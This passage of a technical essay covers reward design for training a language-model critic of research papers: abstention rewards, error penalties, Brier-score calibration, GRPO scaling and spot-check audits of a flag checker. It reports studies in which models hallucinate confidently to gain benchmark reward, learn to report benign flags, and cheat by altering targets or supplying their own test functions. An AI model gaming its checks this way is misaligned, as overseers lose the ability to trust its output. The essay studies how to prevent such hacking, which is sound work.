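When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining never scores higher than guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any grading scheme that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, since any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. They argue that this is why language models keep producing confident falsehoods after training, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Rewarding a critic for reports that match a list of raw flags has the same effect. The critic gets 0 both for staying silent and for reporting a problem that isn't on the list, so it maximizes its expected reward by always reporting something, even when the paper has no faults.

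They propose penalising wrong answers by t/(1 − t) and stating t in the prompt, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they point out that an error penalty L is equivalent to a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains with such a reward and uses its size to control how often the model abstains.

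Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The rest of the evidence therefore concerns training.

### Training with three rewards

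In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents with each question. They compared a two-valued reward, which treats an abstention as a wrong answer, with a three-valued one.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
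| +1 if right, 0 if abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by 3.7 points. The model also abstained mostly where it should have. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. At −0.5 the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong, and at +0.5 it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. They concluded that a reward of zero is best, based on the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 51.5, and the one trained with zero about 49.2.

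Mechanical checks can make a model abstain too much, as another result from the same paper shows. When a simple rule-based program, rather than a language model, graded the answers, the trained model abstained on nearly every question. It got 3.6% of questions wrong and almost none right. This is probably because the program rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, so almost any answer seemed likely to lose reward.

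Statcheck could have the same effect. Schmidt estimates that it catches only 52% of errors when the results it never reads are included. If a report earned one point when statcheck flagged the result and lost one point when it didn't, a critic with no information about which results statcheck had read would gain on average from reporting an error only if the probability of an error was above about 96%.

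### How large a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty's size. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and changed only λ between the main runs.

| λ | Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstained on easy puzzles | Abstained on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 15% | almost never | almost never |
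| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.50 to 0.83 | under 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | 0.91 | under 1% | about 10% | over 95% |
| 20 | 0.95 | none | always | always |

The run with λ = 10 nearly failed too. Around step 80 the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, and it did not recover until step 300. A trainer who stopped at step 100 would have abandoned a run that later produced a useful model.

This also means a trainer shouldn't automatically set λ to the real penalty for a mistake. When the evaluation deducted 20 points for each wrong answer, the model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while the model trained with λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle and scored zero.

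The trade-off was less favourable on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of problems and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. With λ = 1, it answered 87.6% of problems correctly and 6.25% incorrectly.

### A critic that abstains on everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such collapses. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. Training adjusts the log-odds of a, and the gradient on the log-odds is multiplied by a(1 − a). If answering loses points on average, a falls towards zero, and so does a(1 − a). The same factor multiplies the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model, so once a is close to zero, neither the reward nor the penalty can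 change it much. Because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, losses on hard questions also stop it from answering easy ones.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything lost points. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though this was a single run.

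The average reward rises during such a collapse, from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

A research critic is especially prone to collapse because sound results far outnumber wrong ones. If an untrained critic picked results at random in the invented example, the checker would confirm 6% of its reports, and reporting would lose points on average at any λ above 0.064. Even a critic with a third of its reports confirmed would lose points at λ = 1. A trainer could start without a penalty and raise λ once most reports earn a reward. This schedule follows from the condition for collapse, but the experiments described here kept λ fixed in each run.

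GRPO's scaling doesn't change the threshold in a large group, but in a small one it can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one reports a fault. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that report has an advantage of +2.65 if the checker confirms it and −2.65 if not, whatever the value of λ. With λ = 9 the critic should report only when it is more than 90% sure, but groups like this train it to report whenever it is more than 50% sure. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two advantages would be +0.88 and −7.88. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem because they used λ = 1, for which the threshold is 50% anyway.

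### Rewards for stated confidence

The trainer can have the critic always name its suspected fault and say how sure it is, so that it never has to choose between reporting and abstaining. Users can then hide reports below a confidence level they choose. For this to work, the critic has to earn the most reward, on average, when it states its true confidence.

A scoring rule with that property is called proper, and the best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward:

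reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if not, and q is the stated confidence. If the grader accepts the answer with probability p, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer the grader is most likely to accept.

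The logarithmic score is a proper rule but lacks that second property, because it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of these paragraphs for two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

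| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a critic that gave every result in the invented collection a 5% chance of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the trained model was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

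The formula also gives a critic that is nearly always wrong little reward for early improvement. The best average reward is p², so raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds less than 0.01. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and gave it double weight in their experiments. On the mixture that had made the abstaining model collapse, their small model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69%, and it answered more questions after thresholding. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they did not test confidence stated in words.

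Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite ranking on mathematics, where the three-valued reward beat a version of the Brier method whenever errors carried a penalty. The two results may be compatible. The model in the mathematics study was right 88.6% of the time without a penalty, and at that accuracy answering everything has a positive expected reward for any λ below about 7.8. An untrained research critic is probably closer to the mixture on which answering everything has a negative expected reward.

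### Confident about the flag, not the error

Both kinds of reward have the same weakness when the grader is a list of raw flags. The proof by Damani and colleagues concerns the probability that the grader accepts the answer, not the probability that the answer is true. Their grader for HotpotQA accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so their calibration error of 0.03 measures agreement with that grader. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, but a critic trained on raw flags would learn the probability of a flag rather than of an actual error.

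The table shows what a fully trained critic would say about mismatches in the invented example, if it could recognise corrected p-values.

| Class | Results | Confidence learned from raw flags | Confidence learned from adjudicated flags | Share that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected p-values | 150 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Other mismatches | 550 | 82% | 73% | 91% |

When rewarded on raw flags, the critic is most certain about the mismatches where nothing is wrong. Its average reward for reporting them is also higher, at 1.00 per report compared with 0.67 for the other mismatches. Its calibration error would be zero if measured against more raw flags but 0.29 if measured against the truth, and only people who had read the papers could discover this.

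Adjudicated flags remove the false certainty but leave the critic underconfident about the other mismatches, because 100 real errors have no flag and reports of them still count as wrong. People would also have to judge some of the critic's unflagged reports to raise the 73% to 91%.

It takes less work to leave the critic as it is and convert its stated confidence afterwards. If people judge a sample of its reports and find that those at 100% wrongly flag corrected p-values, while those at 82% usually identify real errors, a conversion table can fix both numbers. This fails if the critic also flags some class of real errors every time, because it would state 100% for those too, and no conversion could separate them from the corrected p-values.

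### Masking doubtful flags

Masking avoids rewarding these reports without anyone having to decide whether they are right. Suppose two of eight responses report a real error, two report a corrected p-value and four report unflagged results. The trainer drops the two doubtful p-value responses before computing the mean and standard deviation. After normalization, the reports of the real error receive +1.41, the four unflagged ones receive −0.71, and the masked ones receive nothing. Masking therefore leaves the critic's existing tendency to make such reports in place, whereas a reward of zero would give them −0.58 and discourage them.

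Masking flags leaves fewer examples to train on. Masking corrected p-values in the invented collection removes a quarter of the flags, and the critic learns nothing about errors from a paper whose only flags are doubtful. A cruder rule, like the one described earlier that sets aside every flag from papers that mention a correction, removes even more examples.

Losing the hardest training examples is worse. To learn that one p-value of .11 reflects a Bonferroni correction and another a copying mistake, the critic has to train on both and be rewarded differently for each. If the trainer masks every mismatch in papers with corrections, the critic trains on neither. It will still encounter such papers in use, and because it has learned elsewhere that a p-value that doesn't fit its test is usually an error, it will probably flag Bonferroni-corrected values as errors with some confidence.

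Che and colleagues ran two related tests, though neither concerns flags on papers. In simulations, they removed the Brier score's training signal whenever stated confidence was below the threshold for answering. The learned confidence moved to the threshold, and the resulting decisions were never better and sometimes worse. Masking protected a model in the other test, where they removed the reward signal from hard trivia questions. The model kept answering the easy ones, with a median probability of 1.000 throughout. A trainer who sees a critic abstaining more and more could therefore mask the classes that produce most of the penalties and bring them back later.

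Masking does the least harm where the critic couldn't have found the explanation anyway, for example when text conversion has turned an equals sign into a digit. The trainer might prefer to reward "cannot tell" outright for such flags. Wei and colleagues tried something similar with questions that their model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, giving +1 for abstaining on those and −1 for any other response. The score for right minus wrong answers fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the list of questions, which stayed fixed as the model learned to answer more of them. A list of flags that nobody could resolve from the converted text wouldn't go out of date this way, but a person would have to draw it up.

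## Spot-check audits: which flags to review and how many

A trainer who can't have people judge every flag can have them judge some, either to measure the checker or to deter the critic from reporting benign flags. Measuring the checker means finding out how precise its flags are, which classes are mostly benign, and how many errors it misses. A few hundred judgements are enough for a useful measurement. Deterrence means penalising the critic whenever a reviewer catches it reporting a benign flag. This takes many more judgements, and GRPO's scaling makes it harder.

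The trainer needs some outside judgement for either purpose. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted responses without also losing correct ones. In their language-model experiment, a correction based on audits of some responses reversed the fall in correctness.

### How many flags to judge

Suppose a checker has produced 100,000 flags and 67% of them are real errors. If people judge n flags picked at random, the 95% margin of error on the precision is 1.96 · √(0.67 · 0.33 / n).

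| Flags judged | Margin of error, in points | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.2 | 8 hours |
| 400 | ±4.6 | 33 hours |
| 1,600 | ±2.3 | 133 hours |

Halving the margin of error requires judging four times as many flags. For most purposes 400 flags are enough, since few decisions depend on whether precision is 65% or 70%. Judging all 100,000 flags would take about 8,300 hours.

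The margin of error is too narrow if reviewers save time by judging several flags from the same paper. Flags in one paper tend to share a cause, so each extra one adds less information. With m flags per paper and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If reviewers judge five flags in each of 80 papers and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 3. The 400 judgements give only as much information as 133 independent ones, and the margin is ±8 points.

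A larger sample also doesn't correct the reviewers' own mistakes. If they misjudge 7.7% of flags, the rate estimated earlier from disagreements between scientists, they will on average report a precision of 64% instead of 67%.

### Rare classes and missed errors

A random sample gives little information about rare classes of flags. If a class makes up 1% of flags, a sample of 400 will contain about four flags from that class. Even if all four are benign, up to 49% of the class could still be real errors.

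Stratified sampling lets the trainer check rare classes of flags without judging many more flags overall. A program sorts the flags into classes, and the trainer draws a chosen number from each. Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of the flags, and reviewers judge 40 flags from it and 360 from the rest. If all 40 are benign, at most about 9% of the class are real errors. To get the overall precision, the trainer weights each class by its share of all flags, and the margin of error grows only from 4.6 to 4.8 points. The rare class deserves 10% of the judgements because a critic that learns to recognise it may start to report it far more often.

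A program can sort flags only by known causes, so the other 360 flags should be drawn at random. A sample of that size has a 97% chance of including at least one flag from any unknown class that makes up 1% of the pool.

To find the errors that the checker missed, the trainer needs to review a separate sample of unflagged results. In the invented example, a sample of 400 would contain only about four errors. From those four, the trainer would estimate that the checker catches 81% of real errors, but the 95% interval would be 63% to 92%.

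Schmidt estimates that most of the errors statcheck missed in the hand-checked papers were in results it never read. Reviewers would find missed errors faster if they stratified here too, sampling these results separately from those that statcheck read but did not flag.

### When to spend the judgements

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built tasks whose true reward a program can compute exactly, then degraded the checker in seven ways and trained models against each version. They report that they could predict which kind of reward hacking a run would show from an audit of the checker alone, done before training, and a short pilot run that measured how often the reward reached its maximum.

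But one early audit isn't enough, because the critic changes which results it reports during training. If corrected p-values grow from 25% to 60% of its rewarded reports, the precision of all its rewarded reports falls from 67% to 36%. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Much of this update needs no new judgements, because a program can count how often the critic reports each class and combine the counts with the precision reviewers have already measured. The trainer needs new judgements when the critic may have learned to pick out benign flags within a class. To check for this, reviewers could judge 50 recently rewarded reports from the class and compare the precision of those reports with the original figure.

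*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) offers some guidance on when to audit. It studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and gives up a fixed amount of reward each time it checks what its choice earned. The best strategy is to check for a number of rounds and then stop for good, because a learner that skips a round has the same information as before and less time to use it. Over n rounds, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to n^(2/3), faster than the n^(1/2) rate when checking is free.

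This supports judging most flags early, when the results can still influence many training steps. Krueger and colleagues also warn against deciding on observations one at a time, because a single result seldom changes which option looks best, so the learner stops observing too soon. The trainer should likewise request judgements in batches. But their model assumes that each option has a fixed average reward, while a critic's reports change during training, so the trainer should keep some of the budget for later audits.

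It also makes no sense to gather information that can't change a decision. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a situation that every strategy passes through. By contrast, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an environment with an early fork, where every reward is worth observing because all of them bear on the first choice. For a research critic, a flag that all eight responses report isn't worth reviewing in that round, because GRPO makes no update whatever the verdict.

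### The penalty that would deter a critic

Now suppose the trainer wants to make benign reports unprofitable. A report of a benign flag earns 1 if nobody reviews it and costs λ if a reviewer catches it. With an audit probability of a, its average reward is (1 − a) − aλ, which is negative when

λ > (1 − a) / a

This is the earlier threshold for reporting, with 1 − a as the chance that the report goes unreviewed. The table gives the break-even penalty, the standard deviation of the reward for a benign report at that penalty, and the time needed to judge the reviewed share of 100,000 flags once.

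| Audit rate | Break-even penalty | Standard deviation | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 4,170 hours |
| 20% | 4 | 2.0 | 1,670 hours |
| 10% | 9 | 3.0 | 830 hours |
| 5% | 19 | 4.4 | 420 hours |
| 2% | 49 | 7.0 | 170 hours |

A smaller penalty would be enough to make the average reward for benign reports lower than for reports of real errors. In the invented example, reporting a real error has an average reward of 0.80, and at a 2% audit rate, any penalty above 9 brings the average for benign reports below that. With this smaller penalty, the critic would still learn to report benign flags in papers that contain nothing else, because the reward would be higher than for staying silent.

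If a program can identify a class of benign flags, the trainer can give them a soft label of 0 and doesn't need to deter the critic from raising them. Deterrence is useful only for benign flags that the critic can recognise but the trainer's rules miss.

Teachers face a similar problem when students grade each other's work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme in which a teaching assistant regrades some assignments. A student whose grade goes unchecked gets a fixed reward, and a student whose grade is checked gets a reward that depends on agreement with the assistant. Careful grading is the best strategy if the probability of a check is at least

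cost of careful grading / (average reward for careful grading when checked − average reward for guessing when checked)

If careful grading takes effort worth 1 point to a student and earns 5 more points than guessing when a grade is checked, the assistant has to check 20% of grades to make that effort worthwhile.

Gao and colleagues compared giving unchecked students a fixed reward with rewarding them for agreeing with their peers. Every peer-agreement scheme they examined needed at least as many checks as the fixed reward to make honesty the most rewarding outcome, even though these schemes use more information. Students can agree on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, without reading the essay. Similarly, a critic rewarded for matching raw flags can learn features that predict flags but not errors.

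The comparison is imperfect because a raw flag carries information about errors, while agreement among students who haven't read the essay carries none. Students can also weigh the risk of being checked, but a critic changes only in response to penalties it has received. At a 2% audit rate, a critic that makes 50 benign reports has a 36% chance of receiving no penalty for any of them.

### What GRPO does to a large penalty

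Even when a penalty occurs, standard GRPO removes most of its effect. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards limits how negative a response's advantage can get, however large the penalty.

As in the earlier example of abstention, a lone report among eight responses has an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65, whatever the penalty. At a 2% audit rate, a benign report therefore averages +2.54, so training strongly reinforces it despite a penalty that should exactly cancel its reward. No penalty deters the critic in this group unless reviewers check more than half of such reports. The same threshold holds if several responses report the flag, because one judgement applies to all of them. This threshold is close to the rate at which Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect checker to prevent collapse in their worst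 case.

Dr. GRPO keeps the penalty at full size. The report's advantage is +0.88 without a review and −42.9 with one, which averages to zero at a 2% audit rate. But training software often caps the size of each update. If the −42.9 pushes an update over the cap, the software shrinks the whole update, so the critic also learns less from the other papers in the batch.

Rare, large penalties also make the reward noisy. At a 2% audit rate, it takes about 4,900 benign reports to bring the standard error of their average reward down to 0.1, compared with 100 reports at a 50% rate.

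Li and colleagues found that such noise reduced accuracy in a task where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file, and at the start it did so in about a quarter of its responses. One method audited randomly chosen accepted responses and enlarged the penalty so that the average reward equalled that of a full audit. Another audited whole groups of responses and used a smaller penalty. Both reduced cheating while auditing 28% of accepted responses, but models trained with the enlarged penalty ended 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on new problems.

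The smaller penalty is the negative of the reward that the cheating response would have earned, so it is −1 for a critic that earns 1 for a flagged report and 0 otherwise. If the only rewarded responses in a group report a benign flag, changing their reward to 0 stops the raw flag from reinforcing them, while changing it to −1 trains the critic against them, just as inverting every reward in the group would.

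### Random or targeted review

In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, choosing which responses to audit mattered as much as the penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test function. Each method audited up to a third of the accepted responses, and a response caught cheating received the mirrored penalty. The targeted method started with the groups that had the fewest accepted responses, because GRPO reinforces a cheating response most when few others in its group earn a reward.

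Targeted audits brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order left 36 to 52% of responses still cheating near the end of training, and auditing single responses at random left 46 to 56%. The targeted method also used about half as many audits, because its budget shrank as the number of accepted responses fell.

A trainer with a fixed list of flags shouldn't copy that ordering directly, because Li and colleagues needed a separate audit for each accepted response, while one judgement of a flag applies to every response that reports it. If k of eight responses report the same benign flag and the rest earn nothing, judging it removes a total advantage of √(k(8 − k)), which is largest when four responses report the flag. If all flags are equally likely to be benign, the most valuable ones to judge for a research critic are probably those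 that about half of the responses report.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, also found a large difference between random and targeted review. They trained models on mathematics problems, using each model's most common answer as the answer key unless they obtained the true answer, which they could do for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

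| Source of the answer keys | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's most common answer only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen by their effect on training | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Obtaining answers to randomly chosen problems brought almost no benefit, and training still collapsed. Obtaining the answers that would change the advantages most (third row) largely prevented collapse, although it didn't help the smallest model. This method isn't practical, because calculating the change requires the true answers to all problems.

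CARE, a practical method, uses two small classifiers. One estimates whether the model's most common answer to a problem is right, and CARE keeps the most reliable of these answers as answer keys. The other predicts how much a true answer would change training on the remaining problems, and CARE gets true answers where the predicted change is largest. It drops the rest, which was about 55% of the problems for the two larger models.

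Some of CARE's advantage therefore comes from dropping doubtful problems. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the answers they had acquired, even random selection did better than before. A trainer could likewise mask doubtful flags that nobody has judged. Random review may also be more useful for a research critic than it was in this experiment, because a fixed list of flags doesn't get worse, whereas the models' own answers became less accurate as training reinforced their mistakes.

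In peer grading, too, varying the rate of checks can save work. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) considers three students who each grade an assignment as good or bad. If 80% of assignments are good and students judge correctly 90% of the time, a fixed rate of checks requires the teaching assistant to grade half of the assignments. When the rate depends on the reported grade, the assistant grades 18%.

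Their formulas give a check rate of about 10% for students who report "good" and 29% for those who report "bad". Students earn a reward only when a check confirms their grade, so checking "bad" reports more often gives them a reason to notice bad work instead of always reporting "good", the more common grade. The result supports unequal audit rates, but it doesn't show that checking the most suspicious reports is always best.

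*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a working peer-grading system that combines random and targeted checks. By default, the system picks assignments to check at random, but an instructor can change the rule to target high grades. Teaching assistants can also add their own checks, such as when reviewers disagree.

Targeted review makes measurement harder because the chosen flags don't represent the rest. Suppose 25,000 of the 100,000 flags are on corrected p-values, and reviewers judge 1,000 of these and 300 of the others. They find no real errors among the 1,000 and 267 among the 300. Pooling the judgements gives a precision of 21%. The correct calculation weights each judged flag by the number of flags it represents. Each of the 267 real errors represents 250 flags, which gives about 67,000 real errors and a precision of 67%. The trainer can make this correction only if every class of flag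 has some chance of review and the trainer records each flag's probability of being reviewed.
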